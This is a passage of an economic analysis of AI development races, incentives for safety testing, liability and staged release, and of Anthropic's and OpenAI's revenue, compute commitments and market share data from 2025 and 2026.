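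Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, worked out when competing firms can sustain slower development without a government to enforce it. In their model, two firms can change how fast they develop, or pause, at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading model is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. In the main version, a firm sells its gains in capability immediately, so developing more slowly is the same as releasing later.

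When the risk is low, the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown because each would rather race. When the risk is high, they don't race forever, because either firm would gain by slowing for a while even if the other kept racing. At risk levels in between, either racing or restraint can last, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

One example falls in that middle range. A firm with a small lead considers keeping to the speed of safety research, which would let its rival catch up. If the rival will race regardless, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader, measured against its initial profits. That is 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it gets by racing from the start, so it races. With the same numbers, if the rival also slows down after catching up, slowing down is worth about 0.370 to the leader, 7 per cent more than racing.

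A firm's promise to slow down is hard to verify when its best models are never on sale. In another version of the economic model, rivals see a firm's new capability only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, firms continue to hold back only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

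Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous. Teams in their model choose once, so they can use the information only to decide how much risk to take. In the second model, firms keep adjusting and can use it to punish cheating, which gives each of them a reason not to cheat and makes restraint possible. Frontier developers compete repeatedly, so the second model seems the closer fit, at least until one of them expects a lead that nobody can catch.

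Askell and colleagues list what makes cooperation more likely: trust, large shared gains, small losses for a company that cooperates alone, small gains for one that cheats, and large shared losses if everyone cheats. An agreement between companies to hold back products looks like a cartel, but they answer that companies can agree on a level of care and still compete on everything else. That answer works for an agreement on which tests to run. It is less convincing for one on release dates, which would also suit companies that wanted to sell their old models for longer.

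### Whether safety pays for itself

The firm's own loss may be much larger than $5 billion, because customers pay for products that work and a developer that ships a faulty model could lose sales for years. In the example, a firm whose cost of delay is $30 million tests only if its own loss exceeds $6 billion, and tests for 20 days if the loss is about $16 billion. A reputation for reliability can also lower the cost of delay, because customers may wait for a careful firm instead of leaving.

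This argument holds when the buyer is the one who gets hurt and can tell a safe model from an unsafe one. A bank whose AI agent pays the wrong people will notice, and it will tell other banks. Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers can usually judge the safety of complex models beforehand, and waiting for failures to reveal it is a poor plan if the failures can't be undone. The argument fails completely when the harm falls on someone else. For example, a criminal who uses a model to break into hospital computers has no reason to stop buying it.

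Liability and reputation can make the developer bear some of that harm, and even a partial share can make a large difference. At $30 million a day, a firm that had to bear a fifth of the $45 billion of external harm would test for 17 days, one that bore half would test for 30, and one that bore all of it would test for 42, so the first part of the harm adds the most testing. Drug companies also gain from being early, but Askell and colleagues suggest that regulation, liability and the market together stop them from racing to the bottom on safety.

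For liability to work, someone has to trace the harm to a particular model, a court or the public has to act on it, and the developer has to be able to pay. Diffuse harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, can't be traced to one model. A catastrophe does more damage than the developer can pay for, since a company can't lose more than it has. So liability is weakest for the faults that would do the most damage.

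*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which reputation affects sales. Teams share the market in proportion to their speed, but the public may find out that a team has ignored safety, and then nobody buys from it. If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, it takes 60 per cent of the market against a careful rival instead of 50. Ignoring the cost of the precautions and any prize for finishing first, skipping them stops being profitable once the chance of exposure passes one in six.

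A large prize can lead a developer to skip precautions even when it bears the risk itself. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls on the developer that skips precautions, as if liability worked perfectly. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) makes the same assumption in a two-company race, where a safe move advances a company by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) compares companies that are always safe with companies that are always unsafe in a game of this kind. If the chance that an unsafe company loses everything is below about 52 per cent, both companies end up unsafe. Between 52 and 92 per cent, both being safe and both being unsafe are stable outcomes. Above 92 per cent, both companies end up safe.

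The designers chose the prize, so 52 per cent isn't an estimate for any real company. But the result suggests that making developers pay for their own accidents may not be enough, because a firm can rationally accept a very high chance of ruin when the winner gets most of the money.

### Learning from a limited release

Some faults may show up only in use. If a fault appears once in a million uses, 100,000 test runs have about a 10 per cent chance of finding it, while customers who use the model ten million times a day will almost certainly encounter it on the first day. On this view, more weeks of laboratory testing reveal very little, and a developer that wants to know whether its model is safe should let some people use it.

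Whether that is right depends on how people learn about harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn about them as time passes, whether or not anyone adopts the technology, and that some industries can't switch back if it proves harmful. The best policy is then to adopt slowly at first and faster as the years pass without a disaster. With a 20 per cent chance of disaster and half of industries unable to switch back, full adoption takes about 40 years in one of their examples. In another, where the new technology improves faster, it takes almost 60, because the damage it could do also grows. According to the published version's abstract, faster improvement slows adoption only when the damage is large.

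Firms in the 2023 model adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage, for the same reason that the firm in the stopping example tests too little.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes one assumption by making the chance of noticing a harm equal to the share of possible users who have adopted the technology, so nobody learns anything without adoption. In an invented two-year example with no discounting, full use of a model brings society $1 billion a year but has a 35 per cent chance of also doing $3 billion of damage a year. The expected net loss is $50 million a year, so without learning, nobody should release the model.

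If society can learn from a release, a full release loses $50 million in the first year and reveals whether the model is harmful. Society withdraws a harmful model, but there is a 65 per cent chance that the model is harmless and society gains $1 billion in the second year. The expected total gain is $600 million. If nobody can withdraw the model, a full release loses $100 million over the two years. A release to slightly less than half of users still gains about $100 million, because it gives a fair chance of finding the harm while committing fewer people to it.

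Early limited release makes sense when use reveals the fault quickly, the harm done by then is small, and the developer can withdraw the model. A chatbot that gives bad tax advice meets all three conditions. An open-weight model fails the third, because people who have downloaded its parameters can keep running it. Withdrawal also doesn't help once a model has taught somebody how to make a weapon. If laboratory tests can find the fault, the developer doesn't need to release the model to discover it. Gans accepts that such tests could be the cheapest way to learn, but thinks they will miss harms that arise when people change their behaviour around a product.

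Developers can also choose who gets a new model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a laboratory whose new model would help both people who attack computer systems and people who defend them. Releasing it to both at once favours attackers, because defenders have to build and test a repair while attackers only have to work out how to exploit the weakness. Giving it to defenders first was the laboratory's own best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of the sets of assumptions tried. Those assumptions rest on estimates elicited from language models, so the range is a poor guide to how confident anyone should be in the result. The case for giving defenders access first is more convincing than the percentages, and it gives developers an option between selling to everyone and selling to no one.

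Gans's argument is about a planner who counts all the harm a model does and withdraws the model when harm appears. A company will withdraw it only if it wants to. Suppose a released model earns its developer $30 million a day, and a newly discovered fault costs society $50 million a day, of which the developer bears $5 million. Switching the model off would be better for society, but the developer makes more money by leaving it on.

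## Company accounts: how closely revenue follows new models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed revenue alongside computing power. OpenAI's figures are simpler. Friar gives the company's computing capacity in gigawatts, the electric power its chips can draw, and its revenue as a run rate. The last column divides one by the other.

| Year | Computing capacity | Run-rate revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
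|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | over $10 billion |

The ratio may be less steady than it looks. A capacity of 0.2 gigawatts could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25 before rounding, so the true ratio for 2023 is between $8 billion and $13 billion per gigawatt. Using OpenAI's booked revenue of about $13 billion for 2025 instead of the run rate lowers that year's ratio to about $7 billion per gigawatt.

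If the ratio really was constant, one explanation is that computing power limits sales. OpenAI would then sell whatever its chips can produce, and each new gigawatt would bring in another $10 billion. Friar holds this view and believes that more compute in those years would have brought in customers and revenue faster.

The causation could also run the other way. Managers who expect to earn $10 billion from each gigawatt will order a gigawatt for every $10 billion of sales they forecast, and revenue per gigawatt will stay at $10 billion as long as their forecasts are accurate. Friar writes that OpenAI buys capacity in stages as demand appears, which fits this explanation at least as well as her own. She also writes that capacity is sometimes ahead of usage, which couldn't happen if chips always limited sales.

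Revenue and computing capacity may also rise together because better models attract both the customers who pay for them and the investors who pay for the chips. An extra gigawatt would then bring in little revenue unless it led to a better model. Monthly figures might show whether chips or model quality limits revenue, because revenue would jump when a data centre opened in the first case and when a model came out in the second. Anthropic's accounts are more useful than OpenAI's three yearly totals because Anthropic's revenue did not stay in proportion to its computing capacity.

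### Revenue and computing costs at Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, which summarises the filing of 26 October 2026. The company amended the filing a week later to add the third quarter.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per compute dollar | Operating result |
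|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.40 | not given |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.39 | −$1.67 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$0.97 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.8 billion | $1.73 | −$0.57 billion |

Some of these figures are calculated from reported ones. The figures for the first quarter of 2026 are those for the first half minus those for the second quarter. The third-quarter compute bill is derived from a Financial Express report that compute expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent, over the first nine months of the year, which puts the nine-month total at about $18.8 billion.

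Anthropic's revenue rose 31-fold from the first quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, while its spending on compute rose about sixfold. Compute spending fell from 201 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 per cent in the first half of 2026. If the quantity of computing power had determined Anthropic's sales, the two would have risen at similar rates.

Anthropic's cost of serving customers rose 2.3-fold between those two half-years while its revenue rose 14-fold, so each dollar it spent on running models for customers brought in about six times as much revenue. Customers may have paid more for better answers, or each answer may have become cheaper to produce. Anthropic credits its models with part of the saving, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. If that's right, capability raises profit by cutting costs as well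 as by attracting customers, and revenue reflects only the second effect.

The pattern reversed in the third quarter, when compute spending rose by about 77 per cent, revenue rose by 47 per cent, and the operating profit became a loss. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. The company had warned that new hardware might arrive before the revenue it would support. The ratio of compute spending to revenue in a single quarter therefore depends heavily on when suppliers deliver.

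Anthropic's revenue growth had also slowed, from 145 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. (Early reports gave 45 per cent for the third quarter, based on a preliminary revenue figure of $16.8 billion.) Percentage growth tends to fall as a company gets bigger, but the increase in quarterly revenue also shrank in dollars, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.

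The newsletter writer thezvi blames the models. Users disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. Hindustan Times also points to customers' budgets. Large buyers such as Meta and Microsoft were pushing staff towards tools built in-house, and companies of all kinds had begun to limit what their engineers spent on AI. If the models are the cause, revenue depends on how a model ranks against its rivals, but spending limits and in-house tools can slow revenue however good the model is.

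thezvi expected Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in late September, to restore the company's growth. Anthropic's run rate then rose from about $71 billion to $81 billion in October. That is 14 per cent in a month, or about 48 per cent if it continued for a quarter, which is roughly the pace of the quarter before. One month is a poor test, but it gives no sign yet that the better model sped up growth.

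### How much the newest models bring in

OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* quotes a sentence from the prospectus that attributes over 80 per cent of revenue from July to September 2026 to model versions released from April to September, all less than six months old at the time.

This share measures how fast customers switch to newer models, including any customers who switch because the seller changes the default or withdraws the old model. It does not prove that new models create revenue, because a company with no growth could report a share of 100 per cent if it replaced its models every six months and its customers moved across.

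Anthropic earned $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, all of it from models released before April. In the third quarter, those models brought in less than 20 per cent of the company's $16.96 billion revenue, or under $3.4 billion. Revenue from the older models therefore fell by at least 28 per cent in half a year, while total revenue more than tripled. Without new releases, Anthropic might have kept more of that older revenue, and perhaps added to it, but it would have been selling models that rivals were overtaking.

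Most of the growth also came from customers Anthropic already had. Its net revenue retention was about 900 per cent, meaning that customers who together spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900, even after counting those who left. Total revenue rose about 13-fold over twelve months. If the retention figure covers all customers and the same twelve months, roughly 70 per cent of current revenue comes from customers who were already paying a year ago, which a bigger sales team finding new buyers can't explain.

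Better models don't necessarily explain the rise in average customer spending, because existing customers also bought more products. The share of large customers using both Claude Platform, through which developers build on the models, and at least one of Anthropic's own applications rose from about 30 per cent to over 50 per cent in nine months. A few heavy users could also raise the average substantially, though the recent growth looks broad. The Indian Express reports that customers outside the five largest accounts supplied 64 per cent of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and 79 per cent in the third. Between those quarters, the five largest roughly doubled their spending, while all other customers together more than quadrupled theirs.

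Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 31-fold from the first quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, its models gained 16 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. By this crude measure, revenue grew tenfold for every 11 points, so each point went with about 24 per cent more revenue.

This ratio can't serve as the elasticity in the economic models, because capability wasn't the only thing that changed. Anthropic launched Claude Code, its popular programming tool, in the same quarter the comparison starts. The ratio also differs a lot between companies. OpenAI took two years, from 2023 to 2025, to raise its run rate tenfold, while Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in 2025 alone. If their models improved at similar speeds, the same gain in capability came with about twice as many doublings of revenue at Anthropic,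 which started from a much smaller base. A forecast that converted benchmark points into revenue at a fixed rate would have been badly wrong for at least one of them.

### Whether a model repays its cost before its replacement

Anthropic's margins are hard to compare with other companies' because its models are soon replaced. In the first half of 2026 it kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. That cost excludes building the models, which accountants put under research and development. Other software companies do the same, but they can often keep selling a product for years after building it. As an illustration, OnlyCFO moved half of Anthropic's research and development into the cost of sales, which lowered the margin to 55.5 per cent. That calculation implies that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on research and development in the half-year.

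These figures allow a rough test of whether Anthropic's latest models have repaid their cost. Models released since April brought in at least $13.6 billion in revenue from July to September. If Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar after serving costs, marketing and partner fees, as it did in the first half of the year, these models left it with about $9 billion for the quarter. That is nearly as much as it spent on all research and development in the previous six months. The models also brought in revenue before July and continue to do so.

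These models have probably paid for themselves, though the estimate could be wrong in either direction. Counting the work done on them in 2025 would raise their cost, while leaving out the early 2026 spending on models that customers haven't seen yet would lower it. The third quarter's margin may also have been worse than the first half's.

A company can recover the cost of every model and still lose money every year. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $2 billion after serving costs, and the company spends $3 billion developing its successor in the year the first model is on sale. The first model earns twice its development cost, but the company loses $1 billion that year. Investors have to cover such losses for as long as each model costs more to develop than the previous one earns.

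Anthropic had operating losses of $2.98 billion in 2024 and $8.06 billion in 2025. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts its operating expenses for 2025 at $12.65 billion. Revenue covered about 31 per cent of the company's costs over those two years and about 96 per cent in the first half of 2026. That increase is the best evidence in the accounts that revenue has begun to pay for development.

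The timing makes it unclear whether the revenue led to development that wouldn't have happened otherwise. If Anthropic ordered its chips 12 to 18 months ahead, it ordered the ones it used in the second quarter of 2026 when it was earning about $400 million a quarter. It relied on expected revenue and investors' money to order them. Anthropic still had about $132 billion at the end of June 2026, so that quarter it was short of chips, not the money to buy more.

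Most of Anthropic's headline loss came from an accounting charge rather than from its operations. The company reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but its operating loss was $693 million. The accounting charge was $72.4 billion, mainly on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Alba, Torrence and Day (2026) report in *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* that Amazon holds about $6.2 billion of these notes, which could convert into 1.84 billion shares. At the November offering price of $83, those shares would be worth about $153 billion. When the share price rises, Anthropic owes more on the notes, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. A successful model can therefore increase the headline loss by raising the share price.

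### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Press reports give several totals for Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power, and the totals count different things.

The lowest widely quoted figure for Anthropic's long-term commitments is $417 billion. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that total by early 2026, up from $54.6 billion in non-cancellable commitments at the end of 2025. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* describes the $417 billion as a minimum that would nearly double if cancellable and planned contracts were included.

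The Wall Street Journal's figure of around $450 billion, which thezvi quotes, covers only cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, not the leases through which Anthropic gets its own chips and equipment.

*Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) gives the $807 billion figure, which is the sum of every contract in the October prospectus at its highest possible value. The large contracts that the press has described account for most of that total.

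| Supplier | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $114.5 billion | Minimum through 2033, used or not |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Minimum through 2036, used or not |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Minimum, used or not |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Equipment leases |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | Either side can cancel at 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Nscale and Lambda | up to $86 billion | Rented Nvidia chips, to 2033 and 2034 |
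| Google and others | $125–150 billion | Anthropic's estimate for further chips, 2028 to 2031 |
| Sum | $762–787 billion | |

econjared, in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, arrives at a similar total of $795 billion and classes $516 billion of it as broadly non-cancellable. That is the more useful number for judging how tightly the contracts bind the company, since the SpaceXAI deal alone could remove $120.5 billion at three months' notice.

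In the amended prospectus of 2 November, purchase commitments and leases totalled $895.4 billion, and a later amendment raised the total to about $900.9 billion. According to Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic’s S-1*, the $895 billion runs to 2045, and nearly $450 billion of it falls due by the end of 2030. This is a different figure from the Wall Street Journal's $450 billion, which covers one kind of contract rather than everything due by a given date.

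Anthropic would struggle to meet commitments on this scale if it earned only as much per gigawatt of computing capacity as OpenAI did. Reuters reports that the $417 billion covered 3.5 gigawatts of dedicated capacity. Spread over ten years, that is about $12 billion a year per gigawatt, while OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion per gigawatt. The comparison is loose because some of the money may buy other things.

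After Anthropic's revenue took off, commitments grew from $54.6 billion to over $417 billion within months, although the first figure counts only non-cancellable contracts and the second may be broader. This growth is consistent with revenue driving development by making contracts possible, with the chips following a year or more later. But Anthropic and its suppliers may instead have become more optimistic for some other reason, such as the quality of a model they had tested but not yet sold.

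### Investors that are also suppliers and resellers

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and may add up to $15 billion more. Google has invested about $23 billion and may add $20 billion. Both sell Anthropic computing power, resell Claude to their cloud customers for a fee, and build competing models. Critics call such deals circular because the money these companies put into Anthropic flows back to them.

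Circular deals may make demand look bigger than it is. When Amazon invests a dollar in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's servers, Amazon records a dollar of sales that it funded itself. This raises Amazon's revenue but not Anthropic's, which comes from customers who pay to use Claude. A supplier could still inflate Anthropic's revenue by buying Claude, and Microsoft was a large customer. But no customer supplied more than 10 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which limits how much any one of them could have added.

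Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon and Google at least $224.5 billion, and their $41 billion of investment in Anthropic could cover less than a fifth of that. Most of the money will have to come from customers or other investors.

Reselling offers an explanation of Anthropic's growth that competes with model capability. Claude may have sold well because three of the biggest sales forces in the industry were selling it. Cloud marketplaces supplied 11 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32 per cent in 2024 and 47 per cent in 2025, so wider distribution probably explains a good part of the growth in those years. It explains much less of the growth in 2026, because the marketplaces' share barely changed, at 48 per cent in the first half of the year, and direct sales were therefore growing nearly as fast as marketplace sales.

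Selling through cloud marketplaces may also have become more expensive. Reuters calculated that the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar of marketplace sales in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's fees to channel partners rose by $2.7 billion, on marketplace sales of about $7.8 billion. If all of those fees went to the cloud companies, their share rose to about 35 cents. Anthropic has other partners too, so the real figure may be lower.

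Under this arrangement, if AI earns less than the companies expect, the investors lose money on their shares and also lose a customer for their data centres. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" of falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay and promised revenue that never arrives. Google has also tied its further $20 billion to performance targets, according to Alba and colleagues. If those are sales targets, Anthropic could lose financing as well as revenue when a model is late.

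### What fixed costs do to the cost of delay

Owing hundreds of billions of dollars for chips puts less direct pressure on Anthropic to release a model sooner than it seems, because the company owes the money whether it releases the model this month or next.

Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion in its first month, but its developer delays the release by a month. A developer that rents its chips by the hour loses the $1 billion but saves the cost of serving those customers. At Anthropic's serving cost of 15 cents per dollar of revenue, it is $850 million worse off. A developer that has already promised to pay for the chips saves nothing, so it is $1 billion worse off. The $150 million difference would be smaller for Anthropic, because it has more demand than it can serve and could use the spare chips for its existing models or for research.

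Anthropic is not close to running out of money at the end of 2026, so the commitments matter far less than they otherwise would. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, and it raised another $107.3 billion by selling shares in November. The Tech Portal puts the commitments due within twelve months at $69.8 billion, less than a third of those two sums combined.

Later years look harder. If nearly $450 billion falls due by the end of 2030, with $69.8 billion of that in the first year, the rest averages about $117 billion a year. Anthropic's total revenue run rate was $81 billion at the end of October, and it also has to pay staff and partners. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that the company will need annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending. Shareholders also expect revenue on that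 scale. A valuation of $2 trillion, which the shares briefly passed on their first day of trading, requires $519 billion of revenue in 2031, according to econjared's calculations.

These sums give Anthropic a strong reason to want several years of fast growth, but a much weaker reason to cut two weeks from any particular test, unless spending those two weeks would permanently lose it customers. That risk depends on how close the nearest rival is, which the accounts don't cover.

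If rivals' releases decide when a model becomes outdated, a developer that spends an extra month on testing loses one of perhaps six months in which its model is competitive. If the developer's own next model replaces the current one, it can delay the whole series by a month and still keep each model on sale for its full time. The share of over 80 per cent describes Anthropic replacing its own models, so it can't show how often a rival forced the timing.

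Anthropic's compute spending is also becoming harder to cut. Hindustan Times describes a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which the company gets chips from suppliers such as Broadcom and installs them in rented data centres. This should cost less than renting at short notice. The SpaceXAI deal, at about $3.1 billion a month, would cost nearly as much per quarter as Anthropic's entire compute bill from July to September. Anthropic can leave that deal, but it will find it harder to shed equipment on multi-year leases. Most of its customers can still cut back. About 80 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use, and only some large customers have agreed to minimum spending.

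None of the published accounts lists safety testing separately, so they don't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI spent more or less on it as revenue grew. Anthropic does estimate that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. It keeps earning revenue from such customers while it investigates them, and it told investors that stricter enforcement could reduce its revenue by an amount it can't predict.

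## Market data: whether customers follow capability and profit from it

A company's accounts record what it sold but not what its customers could have bought instead. Some of that information is available from gateways, which connect a customer's software to hundreds of models from competing developers. A gateway's operator can see when customers switch from one model to another.

### Whether buyers move to better models

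Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used records from OpenRouter, the leading gateway, and Microsoft's cloud service Azure. They collected prices and token counts for more than 600 models from OpenRouter's website. The Azure records follow individual firms from July 2023 to June 2025. The researchers compared models using an index that combines eight benchmarks into one score.

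The leading models changed quickly. The ten most used models in December 2025 held only a fifth of the market four months earlier, and none of them existed ten months earlier. Customers were also moving to better models. The median score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, according to a passage from the study's published version quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. The price of matching the best models of 2023 has fallen about a thousandfold, yet the average price customers paid per token hardly changed, so they seem to have spent the saving on better models.

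Most customers still use models well below the best available, and these models produced nine-tenths of the tokens in the study. Programmers chose models close to the frontier, while people who wanted role-play or translation used much weaker ones. Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards, tracks what its customers spend on AI. Its *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that four frontier model lines, Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol and Astra, received 69.5 per cent of that spending in October 2026. The best models therefore seem to bring in most of the revenue from a minority of the usage.

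A new model's users may have switched from a rival's model, upgraded from an older model by the same developer, or not used a model for that job before. Customers who only upgrade may add little revenue. Demirer and colleagues found that new models in Anthropic's Sonnet line mostly took users from older Sonnets and barely affected rivals. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 grew without immediately taking users from other models. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier analysis of OpenRouter, also found that some releases enlarge the market and others replace existing use.

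Fradkin found many applications using several models at once, possibly because customers pick the best model for each task. In the Azure records, the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25 to 50 per cent in two years, but most of those firms gave over 90 per cent of their work to a single model. They were probably trying out the others rather than picking the best model for each task.

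Customers look less loyal in more recent records. Vercel, which hosts software for developers, runs a gateway that carries more than 100 trillion tokens a month. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026) reports from Vercel's November index that use of a model typically peaks within four weeks of release and has a half-life of about six weeks. Three in four teams leave a model within a month of its peak, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*. Of the teams that switch, four in five choose a newer model and six in ten go to a different developer.

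Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) found almost the opposite. Among 150 technical leaders, only 11 per cent had changed provider in the past year, while 66 per cent had upgraded to a newer model from the same one. Menlo invests in Anthropic, and the survey is more than a year older, but the difference in customers probably matters more. Changing models on Vercel's gateway takes one line of code, which gives people who want to change models frequently a good reason to use it.

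Ramp's payment records include firms that never use a gateway. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that in these records the share of firms paying Anthropic rose from 16.6 to 44.8 per cent in the year to October 2026, while OpenAI's share stayed at 40.6 per cent. Only 56.8 per cent of firms paid for any AI, so at least half of those must have paid both companies. A firm can shift most of its work to a better model without cancelling the old one, and the shift won't appear in a count of paying customers.

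None of these groups represents the whole market. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) puts OpenRouter at just under 1 per cent of it. Programming makes up nearly half of OpenRouter's recent tokens, and its customers are disproportionately start-ups. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey of large companies by the investment firm a16z, gives OpenAI about 56 per cent of their spending on models. On Vercel's gateway, Anthropic took more than 60 per cent every month from December 2025 to August 2026.

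### What a release date can reveal

Customers may move to better models because the models are better, or because of something else that happened at the same time. To separate the two, economists look for a natural experiment, an event that changes one thing and leaves the rest unchanged. A model release may serve as one, because the developer's best model improves overnight while its customers and their budgets stay much the same. A researcher can compare use just before and just after the release, ideally alongside customers whom the new model doesn't affect. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) uses dates this way, treating OpenAI's releases and price cuts in 2023 and 2024 as shocks to the supply of AI.

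Capability rarely changes alone. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, the model scored slightly higher than GPT-4 Turbo on a standard knowledge test and cost less, so either change could explain a jump in use. Developers also advertise and choose their release dates, and they may wait for new chips or hurry to answer a rival. Customers may postpone work if they expect a new model, then try it for a week out of curiosity.

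Two releases in September 2026 came closer to a fair test. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days apart and at the same price. Over the first 12 days, Astra took 7.7 per cent of all spending on Vercel's gateway and Fable 5.1 took 3.7 per cent, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Price can't explain that gap, and Anthropic already had far more business on the gateway. But Anthropic's customers could also choose Claude Opus 5, which cost about half as much per token as the previous Fable, so Opus 5 may have taken some of the spending that would have gone to Fable 5.1.

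In another case, export controls took Claude Fable 5 off the market for three weeks, until 1 July 2026, so the developer didn't choose the dates. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that the model's daily volume returned almost exactly to its earlier level when it came back, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it. The model was the same, so demand for its capability had continued despite the gap, although most of the work now came from other customers.

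This could reassure a developer considering three more weeks of testing, though it is evidence from only one model on one gateway. But Opus 5 came out later in July, and Fable 5's share of the gateway's spending fell from 13.2 per cent that month to 4.9 per cent in August. Anthropic kept much of the business because more of the departing teams chose Opus 5 than any other model.

### Falling prices

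In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption, because people would find new uses for cheaper power. Many investors expect the same of AI and call it the Jevons paradox. But a price cut raises a developer's revenue only if the price elasticity, the percentage change in use for each 1% change in price, is above 1 (ignoring the minus sign).

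The effect of OpenAI's 80 per cent price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna on customer spending depends heavily on the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is constant, spending after the cut is 0.2^(1 − elasticity) times what it was before. An elasticity of 1.5 would more than double spending, 1.1 would raise it by 17 per cent, and 0.5 would reduce it by 55 per cent.

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from daily price changes among companies that serve the same model, so a customer who switches between them gets the same capability. They found elasticities just above 1. But when one company cuts its price, some of the customers it gains come from another company serving the same model. The whole market therefore responds less, and the researchers doubt that lower prices raise total spending in the short run. Over several years, customers can build new products around cheap models,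 which a study of daily changes would not capture.

*State of AI* (2026), which analyses 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, gives a much lower figure. A model that costs 10 per cent less gets only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. But the estimate compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better. If customers choose an expensive model for its quality, price will appear not to matter to them even when it does.

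*The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports from Ramp's data that the average price firms paid per token had fallen by 41 per cent since March. Token spending on Ramp rose by 42 per cent in July, then by only 1.5 per cent across August and September. In October AI spending rose by 1.65 per cent while the average price fell by 21 per cent. If both October figures cover the same purchases, token use rose by about 29 per cent, which implies an elasticity of about 1.07. That is close to the estimate from OpenRouter. However, use would probably have grown even at constant prices, so the effect of price alone was smaller.

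Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, concluded that the Jevons paradox no longer held. Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026) reports his explanation that many jobs need only a certain amount of intelligence, so once a model is good enough at accounting, a better one adds little. He conceded that new models might change this. Glyman has an interest in the subject because Ramp buys tokens and sells software for controlling spending, but his explanation fits the weak demand for frontier models outside programming.

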